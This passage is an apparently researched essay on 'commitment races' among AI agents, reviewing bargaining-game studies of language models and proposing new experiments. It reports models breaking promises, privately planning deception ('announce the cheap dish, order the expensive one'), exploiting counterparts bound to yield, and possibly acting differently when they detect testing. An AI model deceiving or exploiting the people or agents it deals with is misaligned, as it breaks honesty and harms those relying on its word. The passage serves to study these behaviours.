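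Kokotajlo's question about which sort of agent people will build has no single answer, and the answers change quickly. Cooperation fell from 50.3% in GPT-4o Mini to 6.3% in GPT-5 Mini, while it rose from 8.3% in Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% in Gemini 3 Flash. Models from the same developer can also differ a great deal. GPT-5.3 cooperated 23% of the time, and GPT-5.4 did so 48% of the time.

These changes over generations are in cooperation and shouldn't be read as changes in bargaining. Affonso found that models with high cooperation rates didn't demand less than others in the demand game. To learn how a new model bargains, a developer will have to test its bargaining directly, and again for the next version.

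### Promises that don't bind

An agent can try to commit by announcing what it will do, but this works only if the agent tends to keep its word and others expect it to.

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, tested whether language models keep their promises in six games, each played once. They told a model what it and the other players had publicly announced, then asked for its actual move. Breaking a promise carried no penalty. On average, the nine models tested broke their promises 56.6% of the time. Qwen3-30B had the lowest rate, 29.4%, and Gemini 3 Flash the highest, 68.2%.

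On average, the models broke their promises 72.9% of the time when they could gain without making the group worse off, and 38.4% of the time when they could gain only at the group's expense. Most models usually didn't acknowledge in their explanations that they were breaking a promise. But the experimenters had made the announcements on the models' behalf, and a model may be less likely to keep a promise it didn't make itself.

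One of the games, El Farol Bar, is similar to Chicken. Each player decides whether to go to a bar that is enjoyable only if fewer than half of them go. A player who announces a visit and then learns that too many others have done so too does better to stay home. Shi and colleagues count staying home in this case as a profitable opportunity to break a promise, and models took nearly all such opportunities in this game. This resembles an agent in the ten-unit example that announces a claim of 8, hears that the other side has announced the same claim, and backs down. If agents could only make announcements, they would often not be locked into incompatible demands.

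The same flexibility makes it harder to deter unfair demands. Yudkowsky's policy requires an agent to refuse a bad offer even when accepting would bring a higher immediate payoff. A model that drops its announced plans whenever another move has a better payoff can't protect itself by announcing that it will refuse.

In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let models make their own announcements. Five agents played ten rounds of one of the same six games. In each round, every agent wrote a private plan, announced a move in turn, and chose its actual move after hearing all the announcements. The agents were GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 or Llama 4 Maverick.

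How often each model broke its word depended heavily on the game. In single-model groups, the rates ranged from 15.3% to 96.7% for GPT-5.2, from 0% to 61.9% for Claude Opus 4.6, and from 10.2% to 98.6% for Llama 4 Maverick. Where the rates were highest, the agent's private plan had already described the deviation more than 90% of the time. In a restaurant game, for example, a plan might read "announce the cheap dish, order the expensive one". Some models became more honest with experience. Every Claude agent broke its word in the first round of the restaurant game, but only 6% did in the second.

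The researchers then mixed different models and found that the models treated announcements differently. In the restaurant game, five diners split the bill equally. If all of them order the cheap dish, each gets 3 points, and if all order the expensive dish, each gets 2. But each diner does better by ordering the expensive dish, whatever the others do.

| Group | Single Llama agent's points per round | Points for each of the other four |
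|---|---|---|
| One Llama, four GPT-5.2 | 0.82 | 2.37 |
| One Llama, four Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.02 | 2.62 |

If the other four agents always ordered the expensive dish, these scores would mean the Llama agent ordered the cheap one in about 31% of rounds with GPT-5.2 and 52% with Claude. Shi and colleagues conclude that Llama treated announcements as commitments to coordinate around, while GPT-5.2 and Claude treated them as cheap talk. The difference persisted for all ten rounds. When Llama announced last, after hearing everyone else, it did even worse, earning 0.23 with GPT-5.2 and −0.10 with Claude.

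This bears on the third link in the race, whether the other side sees a commitment and believes it. An agent that takes announcements at face value gives the first-mover advantage to anyone willing to announce a high demand, so its counterparts don't need to bind themselves. The effect was strongest in the restaurant game, though, where going along with others directly benefits those who don't. The gaps were below 0.4 points in the El Farol Bar game and in another game where someone has to give way for the good of the group, so the evidence is weakest in the games most like Chicken.

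### Devices that do bind

Cobben and colleagues tested contracts on six models. They added a few sentences to each scenario telling the model that the other party had signed a binding agreement to take a particular action. In Chicken, the action was to swerve, and crashes rose from 6% to 38%. When they told the model only that the other party had sent a message promising to swerve, crashes rose to 26%.

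These crashes happened because the experimenters told each side that the other had to swerve, which gave both a reason not to swerve. If the contracts had really bound both parties, nobody would have crashed. The test therefore shows what happens when two agents each believe a false report that the other has committed to yield.

The results also give a rough idea of how readily models exploit a counterpart that can't fight back. If a model's choices for the two sides are independent, a crash rate of 6% means that each side holds about 24% of the time. Models hold 51% of the time when the counterpart has promised to yield, and 62% when a contract binds it to yield. A model that believed the contract and always chose its best response would hold every time. So models often, but not always, exploit a counterpart bound to yield, and a promise has much of the effect of a contract.

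In Kokotajlo's terms, the contract condition shows how far the models are bullies but not how far they are cowards, so it tests only half of best-responding. To learn whether an agent gains by committing to a high demand, researchers would need to tell the model that the other party cannot back down from its demand, and see whether the model gives in. They could do this with almost the same prompts.

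Reinforcement learners have used a device that binds only by mutual consent. Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, gave each agent three decisions per turn:

1. It proposes an action for itself.
2. It sees everyone's proposals and decides whether to commit to the whole set.
3. If every agent commits, the environment carries out the proposals. Otherwise, each agent chooses an action freely.

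The agents learned all three decisions from their own rewards. In the prisoner's dilemma, they learned to propose cooperation and commit to it, and they stopped cooperating when there was no agreement. Agents trained by a standard method without a commitment device ended up defecting.

In another game, one player could gain 2 only if the other lost 1, and both got nothing otherwise, so no single-turn deal benefited both. When the agents could commit to several turns at once, they learned to alternate who won, averaging 0.5 each per turn. With a version of the method that steers proposals towards deals that benefit everyone, groups of up to ten agents also learned to contribute to a common fund.

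The device works because it gives every agent a veto. An agent that proposes to take eight of the ten units can't bind the other to accept two, or even bind itself to keep demanding eight if the other declines. Zhu and colleagues found that their agents had learned to accept one-sided deals, in which they defected while the other side cooperated, but the other agent's veto blocked these deals. The study supports the idea that agents can learn to use commitments well, but its device removes the gain from committing early, which is the first step toward a race.

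Programs are closer to the commitments that worry Kokotajlo, because each side can write one without the other's consent. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, had the language model Kimi K2 write Python programs to play open-source games for it. After ten moves, both agents saw the result and could write new programs, and they did this ten times. The researchers told some agents to maximise their payoff, others to do so without deception, and others to deceive where it helped.

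The experiments used the repeated prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game, in which two players move around a grid and can gain one point by taking a coin that makes the other player lose two. The programs read one another most in the first round. After that, the agents relied more on what they had learned between rounds, and reacted to their opponent's earlier program about 90% of the time. Only agents told to deceive used feints often, and they didn't do much better than their opponents. In a simulated evolutionary contest, agents told to avoid deception also survived in the prisoner's dilemma, but those told only to maximise their payoff took over in the Coin Game.

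This setup tests whether agents can write and react to visible policies, but it provides little evidence about locking in demands. An agent can replace its program after each round, so a mistaken commitment lasts for only ten moves. Also, a program that always defects in the prisoner's dilemma can't force a best-responder to cooperate, while a program that always claims 8 in the ten-unit game can force a best-responder to claim 2.

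Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also measured how well models understand such programs. They showed models the code for 239 strategies and asked whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with a player who always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when comments and revealing names were removed, and 84.2% of the time when every name was scrambled.

Suppose agents could recognise a program bound to a high demand 88% of the time and claimed 5 whenever they missed it. An 88% recognition rate is above both observation thresholds for a demand of 8, so committing to 8 would benefit an agent facing a best-responder whether d is 0 or 10. Committing to 6 would benefit it only if d is 0. A program that always claims 8 should be easier to read than most of those in the test. Graded rejection may be harder to read because it relies on chance, and models made significantly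 more mistakes about programs that randomise.

### From points in a prompt to real stakes

Losing 10 points in one of these games has no consequences for a language model outside the game. Its answers may still show how it would act when more is at stake, but there is reason to be cautious about that inference, given the results Cobben and colleagues got when they tested the same games with a realistic story, with the story and explicit payoffs, and with payoffs alone.

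In the prisoner's dilemma, removing the story and showing only the payoffs lowered the rate of mutual cooperation by an average of 47 percentage points across the models tested both ways. Claude 4.5 Opus cooperated with itself in 98% of the stories but never when it saw only the payoffs. In Chicken, removing the story changed the rate of socially best outcomes by only 2 points on average. Caution in Chicken may therefore carry over between settings better than cooperation does, although the average hides large changes in opposite directions for Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama 3.2 3B.

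Whether a game is repeated also matters. Claude Opus 4.5 cooperated about 70% of the time in Affonso's ten-round games, even though they used bare payoffs and neutral labels. The same model never reached mutual cooperation in the one-shot version with payoffs alone, so a single game would give a misleading picture of how selfish or kind it is.

Models may also behave differently if they realise they are being tested. Cobben and colleagues had another model check 2,666 samples of reasoning for signs that a model had noticed the test and changed its behaviour, and it found them in 0.34%. But a model could notice the test without writing that down. Affonso planned to vary the cover story and the goals given to the models but didn't do so at scale, and says that whether the results carry over to natural-language dealings with real economic stakes is untested.

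The points a reinforcement learner earns determine how it changes. The language models in these studies learned from their scores only by reading the history in the prompt, and their play reflects earlier training on human writing and on what developers reward. Training a model on the results of its own negotiations might change its demands considerably, so tests of today's models can't show what it would demand afterward.

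Researchers could raise the stakes without risking anyone's money by having two agents bargain over computing time that each needs for a later task, so that a clash would leave both less able to finish. If a model refuses unfair demands at the same rate whether it is playing for points, acting in a story or bargaining over computing time, there is more reason to expect the same behaviour in deployment. If the rates differ, points games may still be useful for ranking models, provided the ranking stays the same across the three settings.

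### An experiment in which agents can race

These studies are sensible ways to study cooperation, but a race to commit can't develop in any of them because none lets an agent choose when to bind itself to a high demand that it can't later withdraw. The contracts in Cobben and colleagues' scenarios commit the other party to cooperate. The reinforcement learners' device requires unanimity, and the programs last for only one round.

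An experiment on the race could use the ten-unit game and work as follows:

1. Two agents start with a rough idea of how the other values the resource, and learn more in each of several periods.
2. In any period, an agent can bind itself to a claim or wait. The software that runs the game records the claim and ignores any later attempt to change it.
3. If one agent binds itself, the other learns of this with probability v before the next period.
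4. After the last period, any agent that hasn't bound itself names a claim. If the claims total more than 10, both agents lose d.

When agents learn more over time, an agent that commits early loses k. Both agents should know v and d, and researchers should vary the two separately. A simple version has two periods and identical units, and each agent chooses whether to wait or bind itself to claiming 8. If agents that wait yield when they see a commitment and claim 5 otherwise, the formulas from earlier sections predict how often best-responders will commit in the symmetric equilibrium.

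| h = 8 | v = 1 | v = 0.8 | v = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| d = 0 | 60% | 47% | 0% |
| d = 10 | 20% | 0% | 0% |

The change from v = 1 to v = 0.5 is especially useful for working out why an agent commits. If it hopes to make the other side yield, it should stop committing when the other side is unlikely to see the commitment, but it has no reason to stop if it commits out of habit or because the word "commit" sounds cooperative.

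One control condition would remove the choice of whether to commit. The researchers would bind one agent to a claim of 8, truthfully tell the second agent, and measure the second agent's refusal rate, r. In another control, agents could announce a claim but freely withdraw it. If agents react to these announcements the same way they react to binding claims, as Llama 4 Maverick seemed to, the experiment measures trust in words rather than the power of commitment.

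Each model should play copies of itself, other models from the same developer, and models from other developers. The experiment should include copies because identical agents can both insist on getting their own way, as they did in Cobben and colleagues' scenarios. In some games, the agents should value the resource differently, so that Nash's rule and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule recommend different shares.

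About 400 encounters per condition would measure a refusal rate near 17% to within 4 percentage points. The frontier models Affonso tested played each game only once against each fixed opponent, which is too few encounters for that precision. Researchers should also vary the wording, the order of the options and the goal given to the agent, because repeated runs of the same prompt tend to produce the same outcome. When Cobben and colleagues gave 13 models the same scenarios five times, 92% of outcomes matched the most common one for that scenario. Such consistency could also weaken graded rejection by making a model's refusals predictable.

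The positions in the dispute imply different results:

| | Best-responders race, as Kokotajlo fears | Competent agents remove the gain, as Yudkowsky expects | Agents may not converge, as DiGiovanni and Soto argue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response to a binding claim of 8 | Almost always accept 2 | Refuse slightly more than 37.5% of the time for d = 0, or 17% for d = 10 | Differs between models, even capable ones |
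| Timing of high demands | Earlier when commitments are easier to see, despite the cost k | No lasting reason to commit early to more than a fair share | Depends on what each agent expects of the other |
| Clashes | Occur even between agents that agree on what is fair | Rare once both agents are competent | Concentrated in pairs with different standards or expectations |

The first column describes what would confirm Kokotajlo's concern about agents without defences against exploitation, not what he expects of capable agents in general.

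The hardest result to interpret would be that models almost never bind themselves. They might recognize that committing wouldn't raise their payoffs, or they might not think of it. Researchers could compare the models' choices with what committing would have earned them, given the measured refusal rates. If committing would have earned more, the next step would be to train the models on their payoffs from the game. If their demands became higher and earlier during training, that would show that the incentive to race was there all along and the models had not yet learned to follow it. If their counterparts' refusals kept early demands unprofitable even after training, that would be strong evidence for Yudkowsky's side.

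## Whether the value of committing first grows or shrinks with capability

Kokotajlo, Yudkowsky and DiGiovanni disagree mainly about agents more capable than any model tested so far. Capability includes several abilities that affect a commitment race differently. An agent that learns to bind itself more reliably may have more reason to race, while one that learns to spot exploitation gives others less reason to race against it.

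### Six abilities

The table shows what each ability would change in the ten-unit example.

| Ability | What changes | Gain from committing first |
|---|---|---|
| Binding oneself | s, the chance that an attempted commitment holds, rises | Larger for each attempt |
| Checking others | v, the chance of seeing a real commitment in time, rises | Larger |
| Predicting others | Agents learn in advance who would refuse | Larger against agents that yield |
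| Doing harm | d rises, and h may rise with it | Smaller if h stays the same |
| Thinking quickly | k, the cost of committing before learning more, falls | Larger |
| Recognising manipulation | r, the rate of refusing unfair demands, rises | Smaller |

Recognising manipulation is the only ability that clearly reduces the gain from committing first. Kokotajlo has suggested that an agent could test whether choosing each option it considers would amount to being exploited, and reject any option that would. He grants that a clever adversary might look for demands that the test misses.

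Better binding makes clashes more common only until s reaches q, the chance of committing in the mixed equilibrium. Below that point, both players always try to commit, and they clash with probability s². Once s exceeds q, they try less often, so each still ends up committed with probability q. With h = 8, q is 60% for d = 0 and 20% for d = 10.

A leader that can commit only partly can do worse than one that cannot commit at all. Bizzotto, Hinnosaar and Vigier (2022), in *The Limits of Limited Commitment*, studied a leader that can restrict itself to certain sets of actions. If those sets divide its options into separate ranges, its payoff lies between its simultaneous-move payoff and its full-commitment payoff. With other sets, it can end up below its worst simultaneous-move payoff.

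Better prediction prevents clashes, but it also exposes agents who give in to larger demands. Suppose d = 0, half of all counterparts would refuse a demand for 8, and the other half would accept 2. An agent that can't tell them apart expects only 4 from demanding 8, so it claims 5 from everyone. If it can tell them apart, it demands 8 from those who will give in and 5 from the rest, averaging 6.5. Nobody clashes, but the agents who give in get 2 instead of 5. Kokotajlo's hope that firm agents will discourage aggressive commitments therefore depends partly on aggressors not knowing which kind of agent they face.

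Faster thinking can also leave everyone worse off. With h = 8 and d = 0, for instance, reducing k from 2 to 1 doubles each player's chance of committing. The players make better early commitments, but also more of them.

### More destructive clashes and larger demands

Leaving k aside, each player in the mixed equilibrium commits with probability (h − 5)/(5 + d) and expects to lose (h − 5)²/(5 + d) compared with an even split. A more damaging clash (higher d) lowers both figures. A higher attainable demand h raises both, and the loss grows with the square of h − 5.

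| h | d | Chance that each commits | Chance of a clash | Expected loss to each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 60% | 36% | 1.8 |
| 8 | 10 | 20% | 4% | 0.6 |
| 8 | 100 | 2.9% | 0.08% | 0.09 |
| 10 | 10 | 33% | 11% | 1.7 |
| 26 | 100 | 20% | 4% | 4.2 |

In the last row, A demands more than the 10 units in dispute, so B has to hand over 16 units of its own. B still prefers this to losing 100. An agent that can do more harm can often demand more. Dai's example of a superintelligence that demands control over its victims' AI is an extreme case.

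A best-responder would give up any amount less than 10 + d. If A and B could both demand nearly that much, they would almost always commit (q would be close to 1), and each would expect to lose nearly d. More destructive weapons therefore make the race safer only if attainable demands grow more slowly than the harm from a clash. The expected loss stays constant if h − 5 grows in proportion to the square root of 5 + d.

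The reassuring rows also depend on agents adjusting to the danger. If both kept committing 20% of the time as d rose from 10 to 100, with h = 8, each would expect to lose 4.2 units instead of 0.09. People outside the bargain may also suffer. If the harm to them is proportional to d, the expected harm is proportional to d/(5 + d)², which rises until d reaches 5 and falls after that.

### How much a leader can gain

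The standard theorems about leadership compare a player's payoff as leader with its payoff when both players choose simultaneously. *Leadership games with convex strategy sets* (von Stengel and Zamir, 2010) considers a leader that can commit to any strategy, including a randomised one, and a follower that sees the strategy and best-responds. In two-player games without special ties between payoffs, the leader does at least as well as in any equilibrium of the simultaneous game, including equilibria in which a shared signal guides both players. Most of the paper's conclusions fail with three or more players.

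A leader can gain more by committing to a randomised strategy. In Bagwell's game, a leader that commits to producing a lot gets 5. If it instead commits to producing a lot slightly more than half the time, and the ordinary amount otherwise, the follower still does better by producing little, and the leader's expected payoff rises to almost 5.5. As with graded rejection, the other side has to know the odds without being able to predict the result. Los Angeles International Airport has used this idea since 2007 to schedule vehicle checkpoints and canine patrols.

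Leonardos and Melolidakis (2016), in *On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games*, prove that if the leader's best commitment doesn't involve randomising, the outcome is already an equilibrium of the simultaneous game, again leaving aside special ties. The ten-unit example fits, since 8 for A and 2 for B is an equilibrium even if neither player can commit. By committing first, A chooses its favourite among outcomes that were already possible. B prefers a different one, so it also wants to commit first.

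*On the value of commitment* (Letchford, Korzhyk and Conitzer, 2014) defines the gain from commitment as the ratio of the leader's payoff with commitment to its payoff without. This ratio has no upper limit, even in games with two players and two actions each. *Computational Aspects of Stackelberg Games* (Letchford, 2013) proves this with a game like the one below, with the leader's payoff listed first.

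| | Follower goes left | Follower goes right |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader goes up** | 0.01, 1 | 1, 0 |
| **Leader goes down** | 0, 0 | 0.99, 1 |

Without commitment, the leader always does better by going up, so the follower goes left and the leader gets 0.01. If the leader commits to going down, the follower goes right and the leader gets 0.99, or 99 times as much. Replacing 0.01 with a small enough number makes the ratio arbitrarily large. The follower gets 1 either way, so a large gain from commitment doesn't have to make anyone worse off.

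Some kinds of game do limit how much a player can gain by committing. Letchford considers players choosing routes through a network where each road's cost is proportional to its traffic. With n players, committing can divide the leader's cost by at most n, and some networks reach this limit. In the ten-unit example with h = 8, leading yields 1.6 times as much as an even split. Compared with the mixed equilibrium, it yields 2.5 times as much when d = 0 and 1.8 times as much when d = 10.

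These theorems assign the role of leader to one player in advance, so they measure the value of leading but don't show who would win a race to commit, or what the players would lose by competing. Leonardos and Melolidakis don't think anyone has conclusively settled what determines which player leads.

### When moving second is better

Esther Gal-Or showed in 1985 that, with two identical players, the leader does better if the follower's best response to a higher choice is a lower one, and the follower does better if its best response is also a higher choice. In the ten-unit example, B's best response to a larger demand is to claim less, so leading is better.

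Competition on price works the other way. Suppose two firms have no production costs, and each firm's sales are 1 minus its own price plus half its rival's. If they choose prices simultaneously, each earns 0.444. If one firm commits first, it can set a higher price and earn 0.446, but the other then slightly undercuts it and earns 0.460. Both firms earn more than they would by choosing simultaneously, but each would prefer to follow.

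A leader may also reveal what it knows. *First Mover Disadvantages with Private Information* (Gal-Or, 1987) models firms that choose output and have private information about demand. The leader produces less than it otherwise would so that its rival will think demand is low. The follower can nearly always work out the leader's information anyway, and under a wide range of conditions it earns more than the leader. An agent that understands a resource better than its counterpart may similarly give away its knowledge by making the first demand.

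More capable agents would therefore have reason to commit first in some kinds of interaction but not others. The incentive is strongest when two agents are dividing something they both want, and when a larger demand by one makes the other settle for less.

### Unequal capability

When one agent is more capable than the other, the less capable one can have an advantage. Suppose A is a short program that always claims 8 and can't model B. B predicts this perfectly and, if it is a best-responder, claims 2, so its extra intelligence only leads it to give in. If B couldn't predict A and claimed 5, they would clash, but whoever chose A's program would then have less reason to choose one that claims 8.

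A capable agent might even want to make itself simpler, or have a simple program bargain for it. But Dai pointed out in 2009 that an agent's choice to think less may be correlated with its opponent's choice to do the same. If both agents decide to be the simple one, both claim 8 and clash.

Yudkowsky holds that bargaining should neither reward nor punish sophistication, so B should treat a demand for 8 the same way whether it comes from a superintelligence or a ten-line program. Treating them alike removes the reason to become simpler, but when B meets a program that would have demanded 8 regardless of how B responds, graded rejection lowers B's expected payoff from 2 to 1.25 if d = 0 and to 0 if d = 10.

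Whether this is worthwhile depends on what share of counterparts would claim 8 whatever B's policy is. Suppose the others claim 8 only if B's policy makes it profitable, and otherwise claim 5. The table shows the largest share of unconditional claimers at which each policy is still better for B than always giving in.

| B's policy towards a demand for 8 | d = 0 | d = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Always refuse | 60% | 20% |
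| Graded rejection | 80% | 60% |

So Yudkowsky's policy works much better than outright refusal against simple agents that won't adapt. It still fails if nearly all potential demanders are like that, or if they don't know B's policy. B could do better by refusing only programs that someone simplified to exploit it, but their designers would then have a reason to disguise them as programs that were always simple.

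Economic theory gives another answer about which agent leads. Van Damme and Hurkens (2004), in *Endogenous price leadership*, study two firms, one with lower costs, that can each set a price early or wait. They assume that players unsure which equilibrium to expect settle on the less risky one. Both firms would like to follow, but waiting is riskier for the low-cost firm, so it leads. In their earlier work on competition over output, the low-cost firm also leads, because committing early is riskier for the high-cost firm. The low-cost firm therefore gets the better role when firms compete on output but the worse one when they compete on price. The output case is closer to the ten-unit example, and it suggests that the stronger agent would lead without a clash if both knew which was stronger.

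A large enough difference in power might make bargaining tactics unimportant. Suppose A could win 7 of the 10 units by fighting, B would end up with nothing, and the fight would destroy the other 3. A would never accept less than 7, so commitments can affect only who gets the other 3. A can keep nearly all of them by committing first, but if B first commits to fighting unless it gets 2.9, A does better by agreeing and keeping 7.1. If fighting would destroy only 0.1 units, commitments could affect only that 0.1.

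But this argument is about the ability to win a fight without losing much, which can differ from intelligence or wealth. A weak agent can still bargain if it can destroy much of what a strong one values. Kokotajlo thinks an agent facing adversaries that are much more intelligent, or that can simulate it in detail, is probably in serious trouble whatever its bargaining policy. Dai imagines a top tier of rational superintelligences that cooperate with one another and exploit everyone else. Kokotajlo compares this to elites ruling over human societies, which he thinks is typically not that bad, and expects exploitation to be milder if the average agent is more capable.

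### Equal capability

If two agents improve equally, their new abilities may cancel out or make the race worse. Neither has an obvious claim to lead, and each has to predict an agent that is also predicting it. Giving everyone more power to commit doesn't necessarily help. *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* (Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) discusses games in which players first promise one another payments that depend on the outcome. Matthew Jackson and Simon Wilkie had found that when players can make unlimited promises simultaneously, even a game with an efficient equilibrium can end up with inefficient ones. Each player uses promises to change the others' incentives in its own favour, and together they can do worse than if nobody could make promises.

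On the other hand, equally capable agents may also be similar, so that each can treat its own choice as evidence about the other's. This makes Dai's remark about correlation more encouraging. Suppose that with probability c the other agent makes the same choice, and otherwise it commits independently with probability q. Setting the payoffs to committing and waiting equal gives:

q = (h − 5)/(5 + d) − c/(1 − c)

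With h = 8 and d = 0, a 20% chance of matching lowers q from 60% to 35%. The race ends when that chance, c, reaches (h − 5)/(h + d), which is 37.5% for d = 0 and about 17% for d = 10. These thresholds equal the break-even refusal rates, because a counterpart that is sure to commit whenever A does is as bad for A as one that refuses.

This works only for agents that take such correlations into account. An agent following evidential decision theory chooses the action that would be the best news about how things will turn out, so it considers that a similar agent will probably choose the same way. An agent following causal decision theory considers only what its action causes, so it would ignore c and race as before. The correlation also doesn't help two agents whose reasoning has little in common, which is the case that worries DiGiovanni.

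### How more capable models reason about such problems

Newcomb's problem is the standard test of the difference between evidential and causal decision theory. A reliable predictor has already put $1,000 in one box, and $1 million in a second, closed box only if it predicted that the player would leave the first one. Evidential decision theory recommends taking only the closed box, because people who do so nearly always find the million. Causal decision theory recommends taking both, because the choice can't change what is already inside.

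In 2024 Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues published a set of questions about problems of this kind. Some test capability and have answers that decision theorists agree on, while others ask about attitudes on which decision theorists disagree. Models that did better on the capability questions tended to give more evidential answers to the attitude questions. If that pattern continued, more capable agents would have more reason to hold back from committing first against similar counterparts. However, this was a correlation among models that are now long out of date, and it concerned the views they stated rather than how they bargained.

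*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) measures how similar two agents are by counting how often their answers to the questions match. It reports that signals of similarity can induce cooperation. In one of the sample capability questions, Alice must decide whether to wear a sleep mask before facing a version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, which is much like deciding whether to look at the other side's demand. Two agents answering at random would match about 34% of the time, so a match rate of 40% would be weak evidence that they will make the same demand.

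Training can also push models towards causal reasoning. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* examined the effect of training the language model Kimi K2.6 by reinforcement learning in a prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself. The training method reinforces attempts that score above the average of their group. Suppose two cooperators earn 3 each, two defectors earn 1 each, and a defector facing a cooperator earns 5 while the cooperator earns nothing. If half of the copies cooperate, cooperators average 1.5 and defectors average 3. Training therefore reinforces defection and the causal reasoning behind it, even though every copy would earn more if all cooperated than if all defected. Kimi became more favourable to causal decision theory. The researchers want to know how large this effect is in more realistic settings and whether developers can prevent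 it.

In the ten-unit example, the same kind of training would push copies towards the mixed equilibrium, where each expects less than the 5 units it would get if none committed. So training that makes a model a better bargainer could also remove a reason for restraint. The Kimi result is more informative here than the 2024 correlation because it comes from changing a single model's training, but it doesn't show what happens when models train against many different opponents.

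### Commitment power and judgement

Kokotajlo expects advanced agents to find commitment easier than people do, mainly because they could alter their own code. He also expects them to judge better when to commit. An agent that best-responds to others has a reason to stop doing so once it understands commitment races, because others will exploit it. Agents can also learn from human history, which includes many cultures that dealt with binding oaths and with strangers who had different ideas of fairness.

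He adds that an agent can postpone the question. It could decide early to keep studying cooperation, but avoid thinking in detail about what potential adversaries might demand until it has found a bargaining strategy with good properties. This works because a threat can't influence an agent that hasn't thought of it. Making this decision requires much less knowledge than choosing a final demand.

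DiGiovanni doubts that general competence will be enough to handle commitment races, which seem to him unusually subtle and unlike what an agent would have practised. He argues that skill at single-agent problems, or at getting a group to cooperate, doesn't imply skill at these races. He also objects that a constraint against being exploited deters only counterparts that adapt to it, and he makes the same objection to graded rejection. Kokotajlo accepted that refusing to be exploited can still lead to damaging fights with counterparts that don't adapt.

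The two expectations are compatible if an agent gains the ability to commit before the ability to judge what others will consider fair. It needs little judgement to hand its claim to a program that nobody can change, or to let its developers do so. It may need far more to work out what a stranger will consider fair. The agent is most at risk between gaining the first ability and the second, and becoming wise later doesn't help if the commitment can't be revised.

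An agent's capability when it commits therefore matters more than the capability it eventually reaches. Suppose an early system commits to claiming 6 units, and its much wiser successor realises that other agents will insist on 5. The successor is still bound to claim 6, so it clashes with them. DiGiovanni warns that humans could cause the same problem by making poor decisions about commitments and locking them into early AGIs. Even if Yudkowsky is right about how mature superintelligences would bargain, they could still be bound by commitments made before they matured.

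Kokotajlo's case for better judgement is therefore most convincing for agents that have time to reflect before they can bind themselves or meet serious rivals. Developers have some control over this, since they can delay giving a system the power to make irrevocable commitments, but they have less if a competitor's system already has that power.

### Measuring the change with capability

Researchers could measure the gain from committing first directly. Suppose A commits to h, and B sees the commitment with probability v and refuses it with probability r. If B sees nothing, it claims 5. Compared with an even split, A gains:

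v(1 − r)(h + d) − d − 5 − k

The table applies this to three invented counterparts, with h = 8.

| Counterpart | v | r | k | Gain if d = 0 | Gain if d = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Often misses commitments | 0.70 | 10% | 1 | −1.0 | −4.7 |
| Sees them and gives in | 0.98 | 5% | 0.2 | 2.2 | 1.6 |
| Sees them and often refuses | 0.98 | 40% | 0.2 | −0.5 | −4.6 |

If models moved through these three stages as they became more capable, the gain would first rise and then fall. A study that compared only the weakest and strongest models would miss the dangerous stage in the middle. Researchers therefore need to test models at several levels of capability, and should report v, r and k separately as well as the total gain. Morgan and Várdy's work on mistakes is another reason to expect the gain to change direction, because fewer mistakes can remove the leader's advantage when observing the leader's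 move has a cost.

The experiment could use five versions of a model that differ in size but have had the same kind of training. Release date would be a poor substitute for size, since in Affonso's data cooperation rose between generations of one developer's models and fell between generations of another's. Each version would play as the committing agent against all five, including itself, for 400 games per pairing, or 10,000 games for each value of d. Pairings of equals would show what happens when everyone improves together, and the rest would show the effect of one side being ahead.

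Three variations would help explain the results:

- **Thinking time.** Researchers could vary how long an agent thinks before it can commit while keeping the model the same. This would separate capability at the moment of committing from the capability the agent could eventually reach.
- **Deliberate simplicity.** An agent could publicly choose to think less, or hand its claim to a short program. If counterparts then gave in more often, simplicity would be an advantage. If both agents chose it, Dai's correlation would be visible in the number of clashes.
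- **Training on payoffs.** Researchers could repeat the measurements before and after reinforcement learning, against copies and against unrelated models, to see whether learning to bargain raises refusals or only demands.

If Yudkowsky is right, the gain from committing first against an equally capable model will fall to zero or below at some level of capability and stay there, including when clashes are damaging and when the models come from different developers. If the gain instead keeps rising as models improve, capability is making the race more attractive. A gain that disappears between similar models but persists between unrelated ones would support DiGiovanni. The measurements should also include demands larger than the resource in dispute, because a model that holds out for 5 of 10 units may still give in when it stands to lose 100.
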